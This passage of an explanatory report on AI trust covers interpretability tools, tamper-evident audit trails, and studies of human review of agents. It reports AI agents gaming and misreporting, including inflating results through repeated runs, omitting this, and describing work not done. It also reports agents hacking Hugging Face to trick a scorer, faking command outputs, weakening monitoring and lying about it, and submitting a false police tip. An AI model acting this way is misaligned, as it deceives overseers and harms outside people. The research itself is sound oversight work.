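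Models sometimes write down their suspicion that they are being tested. Exame reports that six models studied by OpenAI did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions analysed from real programming work. Whether or not these models write the suspicion down, it makes their test results weaker grounds for trust, as with the earlier loan model that could recognise test files by their dates.

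However, the descriptions are post-hoc explanations too, so they need the same scrutiny as LIME's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. A description could contain a false detail without making the rebuilding worse, and the two copies could learn to use ordinary words as a private code. But the researchers found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they examined, and they confirmed their main audit findings with other methods.

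Another technique, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. For example, it might detect the 0.8 in the cosine problem before the model wrote it down. If two such different methods gave the same reading, that would be stronger evidence than a fluent description alone.

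Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A loan officer usually cannot use them, because they require access to a model's internal activations, which companies that sell access to a model do not normally give their customers.

### Models' reports on their own work

AI agents now carry out long projects and write reports on them, and their users may read only those reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a human technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gains,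 and Fable's did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs and taking advantage of the lucky ones. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even when the new technique does nothing. Fable's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Yet transcripts of their work show that both models recognised that the repeats would falsely raise their scores, and Fable described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

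The reports also described the techniques in detail without making clear that they had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods behind them. Owen and Bye point out that none of this was directly untrue. As in the hint tests, the reports misled by leaving things out. Owen and Bye consider it unclear whether the models were cheating on purpose, confused or incoherent. For someone deciding whether to rely on such a report, the reason matters less than the fact that researchers had to check every result themselves.

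A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did something similar on the same task, though this is still only one task. It had probably seen the original paper in training, and it got the highest score with a partial copy of the human technique. It never mentioned the technique in its account, although it had searched the project's code for the technique's name.

A broader study at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems each. According to Inc. Russia, about 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a scientific integrity check, mostly because they described work the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine systems, judged the papers and passed 11 of its own, more than it passed from any other system. Human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the count of 114 is rough. Some papers also gave figures that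 contradicted the systems' own work logs, which nobody could have discovered from the paper alone.

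## What does an audit trail record, and what can it prove?

Some of the AI-written papers in the Carnegie Mellon study contradicted the systems' own work logs, so someone with the logs could catch errors the papers concealed. A good audit trail lets an investigator reconstruct what an AI system did and who approved it. It is much weaker evidence of why the system acted as it did, and it proves little to an outsider if the system's own software wrote every entry.

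### What a log contains

Suppose the bank runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can look up fees and pay refunds by calling other programs, known as tools. A customer complains that the bank charged her a £12 late fee twice, and the agent pays her £1,200. Its log might contain these invented entries:

| Time | Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Request | Customer 4471 asks for a refund of a late fee charged twice |
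| 10:02:06 | Versions and identity | Model M7 with instructions version 12, acting for customer 4471 |
| 10:02:08 | Tool call | Look up the late fee, using fee tool version 5 |
| 10:02:08 | Result | Amount 1200, charged twice |
| 10:02:11 | Rule check | Refunds above £50 need approval |
| 10:03:40 | Approval | Supervisor Malik approves "refund duplicate late fee" |
| 10:03:41 | Tool call | Pay customer 4471 £1,200 |
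| 10:03:42 | Result | £1,200 paid |

An investigator can work backwards from the payment. The last two entries agree, so the payment system did what the agent told it to. The figure of 1200 matches the fee tool's result, so the agent probably did not make it up. In a log from the previous week, version 4 of the tool returned 12 for the same £12 fee. Version 5 evidently reports pence, and the agent read them as pounds.

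The rule check sent the refund to a supervisor, but her approval entry in the log contains no amount, so nobody can tell whether she saw £1,200 on her screen.

If the log had left out the fee tool's result, the model would have appeared to be at fault, and the bank might have replaced the model and kept the faulty tool. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between recording that an action happened and recording enough detail to reconstruct it. They also want logs to include blocked attempts, retries and handovers between agents. A payment that follows two blocked attempts is more suspicious than the same payment on its own.

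An audit trail needs more than one field to record identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the person who made the request, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any agents it delegates to, and the tool that carries out the action. A log that names only the account used for the payment doesn't show whose authority the agent was using, or whether that person had the authority to give.

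The agent's log also doesn't show who installed version 5 of the fee tool. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that covers such changes. It records technical events, such as training runs and updates, alongside human decisions, such as approvals and waivers of the usual checks. The trail names each decision's owner and gives the reason and any conditions. In the refund case, it might show that a manager had waived testing of version 5 to meet a deadline.

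Nian and colleagues point out that this proposal covers a model's life from training to monitoring, but not an agent's individual tool calls, retries and delegations. The bank would need the trail of changes to find out how the error got into the system, and the agent's log to find out how it reached the customer.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

Someone at the bank might want to edit the log after the mistake, so most proposals guard against this with hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash.

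In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here are three entries from the refund, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fee tool returns 1200 | 0000 | 7c1a |
| 2 | Malik approves "refund duplicate late fee" | 7c1a | e93b |
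| 3 | Agent pays £1,200 | e93b | 52d0 |

Suppose a manager changes entry 2 to "Malik approves refund of £1,200", to shift the blame onto the supervisor. An auditor recomputes the hashes, and the result depends on how thorough the manager was:

- If he changed only the text, the auditor gets 1f88 for entry 2, which does not match the stored e93b.
- If he also replaced entry 2's hash with 1f88, entry 3 still contains e93b as the previous hash, so the link is broken.
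- If he also updated entry 3 and recomputed its hash, every link matches and the log passes. But the final hash is now b604 instead of 52d0.

The auditor can detect the last forgery only with a copy of 52d0 kept where the manager could not change it. A digital signature helps if the forger does not have the signing key, but a bank that holds its own key can rewrite its log and sign it again.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured what each layer of protection adds by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two entries. One version of the log had only a hash chain. A second also had a summary hash for every 100 events, and a third also copied these summaries to a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls.

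| Tampering | Chain only | With batch summaries | With blockchain copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting an alternative history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Checking the chain did not reveal changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. It also did not reveal any alternative history, because each was internally consistent, like the manager's fully recomputed log. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend solving this with a blockchain when the parties have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust, but they accept that an agreed auditor or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

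These protections add little time or storage. Recording an event with the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The paper's abstract presents the full system's totals as the added overhead. About one event in 100 took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the system was closing a batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues project that copies would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At one event per second, copying after every 100 events would leave up to 100 seconds of activity without an outside copy.

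Nian and colleagues report that a system takes a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check each tool call against the rules before allowing it, then write a signed, hash-chained record. That time covers more than logging, but it is still short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds they give for a language model's response. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead of their software as modest but give no measurements.

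Structured entries also make a log easier to search. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search of a plain log for safety-check decisions returned 79 matches, of which only one was relevant. A search of the structured log returned only the relevant entry. A mature commercial logging system would probably have done better than the plain log.

### Missing and false entries

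A hash chain protects entries only after the software has written them. If the refund agent's software never logged a payment, the chain would show no break. If it logged "£12 paid" when the agent had paid £1,200, the chain would preserve the false entry.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this with a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. They made the harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed as valid in all 28 runs.

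Ordinary software can leave gaps too. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepted only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or one other, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls on 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 misleading ones, nearly all from SWE-agent.

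They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. This is more direct evidence about audit trails than the 617 security flaws that Nian and colleagues cite from six open-source agent projects. Most of those flaws concern tools that accept unchecked input from a model, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the logs.

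Records are still useful for finding faults. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to work out what had gone wrong in each run. With the record, the models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code.

But the same models were poor at telling whether a record was genuine. Two of them flagged 49% of altered records. The third flagged 85%, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. A panel of people flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones. The researchers had screened the alterations to make them hard to spot, so crude forgeries might be easier to detect. The models also overestimated the share of their cited evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

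### A second record

Dai and colleagues propose keeping a second record that the harness does not write. They logged everything that passed between the harness and the model in a ledger, then compared it with the harness's record. They treated anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention. Using rules they had fixed before the runs, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and had no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

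The bank's payment system logs every payment, so its log could serve as a second record. If that system shows four refunds from the agent's account and the agent's log shows three, either the agent's log is incomplete or someone else used the account.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that a second record is sometimes necessary. Suppose the bank claims that a person approved every refund above £50 in March, and offers only the agent's log as evidence. The argument goes roughly like this:

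1. In one possible March, the agent paid two large refunds, both approved, and logged both.
2. In another, it also paid a third without approval and left it out of the log.
3. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases.
4. The claim is true in the first case and false in the second, so an auditor who never wants to be wrong cannot confirm or reject it.

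Signatures and hash chains do not help, because both logs would pass the checks. Disproving the claim is easier, since it takes only one confirmed refund without approval, provided the record of approvals is complete. If that record is missing for the hour of the refund, the auditor cannot tell whether the refund broke the rule.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that, before anyone looks at the evidence, organisations state the exact policy, the period, the records, who writes them and the rule for reaching a verdict. The policy's wording matters for the £1,200 refund because Malik's approval satisfies a policy that a person must approve each large refund, but not one that requires approval of the exact amount. Even an approval that named £1,200 would not prove that she had read the figure.

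The second record also has to come from someone the doubter trusts. In their proof, Zhao and colleagues treat systems run by other teams in the same company as independent of the agent. That may satisfy the bank's own auditors, but a customer in a dispute with the bank could reasonably object that both records belong to the bank.

### Recording actions and recording reasons

Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail shows the order of events but not what caused them. The fee tool changed before the bad refund, but the bank might also have updated the model that week. To find out which change caused the error, the bank could rerun the request with the fee tool returning 12 and see whether the agent paid £12. The bank would need several runs because a language model's answers vary. It could set up the test only if the log had preserved the model version, instructions and inputs.

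The log could also include the model's written reasoning, such as "The late fee is £1,200, so I will request approval." This would help the investigator because it suggests a confusion of units. But written reasoning can leave out what actually determined an action. A hash chain would show that nobody had edited the sentence since it was logged, but it would not show whether the sentence was true.

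Developers disagree about whether to log a model's reasoning. Some guidance recommends logging it, along with plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder because its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary information, and a model provider's contract may forbid storing it. They record the action the model proposed and the action the software carried out. If the bank does keep the reasoning, it should label it as the model's own account and store it separately from the record of tool calls and results.

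### Privacy limits

A log detailed enough to explain the refund also contains a customer's complaint, her account number and a record of how quickly a supervisor worked. Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to keep as little personal content as possible, prefer facts such as times and versions to full text, and record who looks at the logs. They also warn against using logs as an excuse to monitor workers or users.

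A log that stores less content provides less evidence. If the bank had stored only a hash of the fee tool's result, the investigator could not have read the number 1200 in the log. Hashing such a short value doesn't protect privacy well either, since anyone can hash every plausible amount and look for a match.

Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt the full content and store it separately from the hash chain. Each event has its own key, so the bank could give an auditor the keys to just three events out of a thousand. The rest stay private only if the auditor cannot obtain the batch key, which opens every event in the batch. The bank could also make old content unreadable by destroying its keys, without breaking the chain. Whether that counts as deletion under data protection law depends on the circumstances, including whether the remaining details still identify someone.

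### Legal duties and standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets the main legal duties on logging in Europe, but they do not apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

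The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the start dates. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The logging rules would therefore cover the bank's loan model if the bank introduced it in 2028, but might never cover it if the bank introduced it in 2026 and did not significantly change its design. The rules probably do not cover the refund agent, since Annex III does not list ordinary customer service.

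The amendments also allow the EU's AI Office to order operators of the systems it supervises directly to keep any data and documents it needs to check their compliance. Those systems include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Zhao and colleagues note that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could therefore satisfy the article with a log that it can secretly edit.

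Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. In September 2026, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, was at the final-draft stage, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that covers logging, was awaiting approval. The European Union cites delays to standards as one reason for simplifying the Act's rules.

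## Do audit trails make trust more accurate in practice?

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of an audit trail on users' trust, so the evidence comes from real incidents and from experiments on people who review AI agents' work. Logs have let investigators establish what AI systems did, but often only months later. People who read such records miss many of the faults in them, and a company can follow every logging rule without anyone reading its logs.

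Nian and colleagues argue that nobody can hold an AI agent to account without a record good enough to audit. Even if they are right, a good record is only the start. The argument that logs lead to warranted trust goes roughly like this:

1. The log records what the system did, completely and correctly.
2. Someone competent and independent examines it soon enough to matter.
3. Faults have consequences. Somebody repairs or withdraws the system, and the people it harmed get redress.
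4. Users can learn what the examiner found.
5. Users therefore trust the system more if it behaves well and less if it behaves badly.

If the bank's refund agent has a flawless log that nobody opens, the log gives customers no reason to trust it.

### How long faults stay in the log

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had records of what the agents did, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

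The news prompted Anthropic to check its own models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* (2026). Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked outside organisations. Anthropic began this review on 23 July, and the earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in its records for about three months, but Anthropic had had no particular reason to search them. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

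Another fault took almost as long to discover. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

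The police also had a record of the tip, but it went unread for 81 days. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, and that the police found it in the website's records after Anthropic contacted them.

The records became useful once someone reviewed them. The police's copy confirmed Anthropic's, and the transcript suggested to Anthropic that Claude was making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The review also showed that Claude's instructions had barred it from logging in or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms.

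Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster check, which blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment and immediately alerts a person. This check might not have caught the false tip, because the model was using a website it was allowed to visit.

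### What outsiders could reconstruct

The attack on Hugging Face also tested whether outsiders can work from an AI company's records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days they spent at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

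Tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them showed that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 then joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

This changed the account of why the attack happened. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's report that the agents broke in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the scorer seemed to be a stronger motive. Their evidence is largely the agents' written reasoning, which can leave things out, but this motive fits what the agents spent days doing.

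The investigators also tested whether their records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

Some of the remaining record was false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents deliberately faked the results of commands. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests of faking, but could not rule out subtler fakes. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so the prospect of an audit gave them a motive to falsify the record. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed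 further cases in which agents had weakened their own monitoring, including one in which the agent falsely denied doing so.

Most transcripts were also too long for the investigators to read themselves, often running to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so AI agents did most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free credits. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of these AI readers missed a large amount of data. Another's summary of an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project did not make clear that this was malicious. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have.

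### Do people notice faults in an agent's record?

Many AI agents show users a trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether people can find errors by reading traces, in three studies of 12 people each. The agent browsed the web to carry out tasks such as ordering a pizza. In one case, the trace listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

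For the last study, the researchers designed a better trace. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to the relevant evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The reported averages imply these counts:

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
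| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new trace, but they did not find more, and they were more confident when they missed one. With only 12 participants, these results are rough. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable, much as readers of a fluent explanation might.

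People who review finished work have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden fault. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

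Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People also did better in the second half of the study (51%, up from 28%), after they had seen how their earlier solutions actually performed. The improvement could have come from that feedback or just from practice.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the pattern holds more widely, a company's reviewers may be alert in the week after an incident and careless again by the end of the month.

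Auditors who sample a log and miss about half the faults they read are still likely to catch a fault that keeps recurring, but they can easily miss a rare disaster. Suppose the bank's auditors read one refund in ten and notice 54% of the bad ones they read, the rate in the trace experiment. Each bad refund then has a 5.4% chance of being found, so the auditors will probably miss a single error. But if a faulty fee tool causes 100 bad refunds, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.054)¹⁰⁰, which is more than 99%, and the auditors can then search the log for the others.

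### Approvals that nobody thought about

Many systems ask a person to approve an agent's riskier actions and log each approval, but a logged approval can be weak evidence of human oversight. In the experiment *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve actions one at a time allowed 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task. Letting people write their own rules in advance worked even worse.

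Part of the problem is approval fatigue, which comes from having to answer too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions had gone through on automatic approval, a setting that some people choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

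Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. A long run of approvals in a company's log may therefore reflect habit or tiredness rather than growing trust.

Reading more carefully does not always help either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the request may not contain the information needed to judge an action. Supervisor Malik, who approved the £1,200 refund, could have spotted the mistake only if she had known that the late fee was £12. An auditor could learn more about her approvals by checking how long she usually takes, or by occasionally sending her a request she should refuse.

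### Records treated as reliable by default

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows how much harm people can do by trusting a computer's records too readily. Horizon was ordinary accounting software from Fujitsu that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in cases the Post Office prosecuted.

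Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed this rule, and courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters could rarely produce that evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's known errors. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions.

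In the Horizon case, people examined the records and the consequences were severe, but the courts assumed the records were correct, the prosecutor controlled access to evidence that they were wrong, and the consequences fell on the people the faults had harmed. The bank could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it disciplined Malik on the basis of the log, which records that she approved the refund but not what she saw.

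The presumption was practical because having to prove that every computer worked would make many routine cases slow and expensive. A reasonable compromise would be to require anyone who relies on a system's log against another person to also hand over the system's known faults and error reports.

### Can auditing become a ritual?

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can turn into a ritual. Checking an organisation's work directly is difficult, so auditors often check its controls instead, such as whether a procedure exists and whether someone signed the form. The organisation learns to produce good paperwork, and the audit reassures outsiders whether or not the work has improved. At the bank, such an auditor would confirm that every refund above £50 had an approval entry but not check whether the refunds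 were correct.

Audits can change behaviour if the auditors are independent, though the danger Power identified is real. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

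The investigation at OpenAI meets only part of this standard. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they read the agents' own records, not just paperwork about controls. OpenAI invited them back twice when they needed more data. But OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators agreed to seven questions, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour had arisen in training. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about the draft.

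Some LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* said that nobody should call such a report independent. This criticism seems too harsh on the report's findings, many of which are unflattering to OpenAI, but fair about its scope. The report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would now prevent or notice a similar attack, which matters more to anyone deciding how far to trust the company's agents. METR has proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

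### What users learn from an audit

Even a good audit affects users' trust only if they hear about it and can judge what it means. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that openness alone would be enough. She argued that transparency ends secrecy but may do little to limit deception, which damages trust more. She also argued that publishing more information can leave people more confused, and that to place trust well they need information they can check and sources they can question.

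One reply to O'Neill is that customers don't have to read the bank's logs if a competent auditor does it for them. They then have to tell a good auditor from a bad one, so they still face O'Neill's problem, though in a more manageable form. Another reply is that secrecy can do terrible damage, as it did when subpostmasters could not see Horizon's error records. O'Neill could accept this, since she claims only that disclosure is not enough.

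A certification label is the simplest way to tell users about an audit. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that a label increased their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, for both low-stakes and high-stakes decisions. The survey did not compare systems that deserved the label with systems that did not, so it does not show whether labels make trust more accurate.

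Labels can even mislead people. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe had not checked applicants thoroughly, and dubious sites had more to gain from a seal.

Irlenbusch describes a large field experiment in which consent forms with more transparency and control led people to let a company use more of their data. They may have understood the consequences better, or the appearance of control may simply have reassured them. A notice that a bank logs and audits every decision could have either effect.

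Incident reports are more informative than labels, but users can misread them too. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched its records, and a company that never searched would have nothing to report. A user who chose the company with fewer published incidents might well pick the less careful one.

Researchers could test whether audit trails make trust more accurate by giving people either a reliable agent or an unreliable one and showing only some of them the results of an honest audit. If the results raised trust in the reliable agent and lowered it in the unreliable one, the audit would have made trust more accurate. If a notice that an audit had taken place raised trust in both, it would have led people to trust the unreliable agent more, as an undeserved label would.

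## Does being able to question an AI make trust more accurate?

An audit report covers only what the auditors chose to examine, while people can ask an AI system about whatever puzzles them. Conversation helps people learn facts about a model, but experiments have not shown that it helps them tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. In one study, people who could chat freely with an assistant gave up most of their own correct answers when the AI disagreed.

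### Why explanations might need conversation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He found that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. A loan officer may want to know why the model refused one baker but approved another with the same income, while the refused baker may want to know why she didn't get a smaller loan. Those questions have different answers, and a fixed list of important features may provide neither.

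People also expect an explanation to give one or two relevant causes rather than a complete account. Which causes are relevant depends on what they already know. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants explained why a boy named George had assaulted someone at school. They gave different explanations depending on whether their listener already knew about George or about the fight.

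Irrelevant detail can lead people to give relevant information too little weight. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from how long he studied, either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about him, people made less extreme predictions, apparently because they assumed the facts mattered. Similarly, an officer who reads scores for eleven features may underweight the one that decided the case.

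A conversation could also test whether an explanation has worked. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed that the explainer should end by asking the listener new questions. An assistant could ask the officer how the model would treat a high but irregular income. The answer might expose an illusion of explanatory depth, in which the officer believes they understand the model better than they do.

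However, people's preference for simple explanations can mislead them. Lombrozo described to people a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or several. They tended to prefer the single disease, even when the combination was statistically more likely. Miller suggests that a designer who wants to build trust may do better with simple explanations than with the most likely ones. This advice is for raising trust, and a system that followed it could make people more confident in a wrong explanation.

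### Asking questions about a model

An early test of conversation was encouraging. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers typed questions about a model. A language model translates each question into a command, ordinary software runs the calculation, and the result goes into a prepared sentence, so the language model cannot make up the answer.

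The researchers recruited 45 healthcare workers, most with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each answered ten questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five using TalkToModel and five using a popular dashboard. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for a particular patient.

If "could not determine" is counted as a failure, healthcare workers answered about 79% of the questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The machine-learning group scored about 94% and 46%. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that took several steps to answer, so much of the benefit may have come from not having to search through menus.

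The experiment did not test reliance, because participants had no patients to diagnose and no advice to accept or reject. Someone can know that glucose has the most influence on a model's predictions and still not know whether the latest one is right. But TalkToModel's users could also ask where the model tends to fail. In a sample conversation, TalkToModel identified a group of 53 patients for whom the model was wrong 62% of the time. An officer who got a similar answer about self-employed applicants would know to be suspicious of the model's predictions for them. Slack and colleagues did not test whether people would use such information in their decisions.

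### Conversation and loan decisions

He and colleagues did test reliance, using the two-stage loan task described earlier. Their 306 participants each judged ten applicants with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. There were five groups of about 61 people:

- One group saw only the prediction.
- Another also had a dashboard with five explanation tools.
- A third reached the same tools through a scripted conversation, choosing questions from menus.
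- A fourth had a scripted conversation that kept returning to the three features they had named as most important to their own decision.
- The last group typed questions in their own words to an assistant built on GPT-4.

In the table, RAIR is the share of cases in which people rightly switched to the AI's answer, and RSR is the share in which they rightly kept their own. The values in the two "matched" columns can be calculated from the reported averages for accuracy and agreement, given that the AI was right about seven of the ten loans.

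| Group | Accuracy | Matched right advice | Matched wrong advice | RAIR | RSR | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
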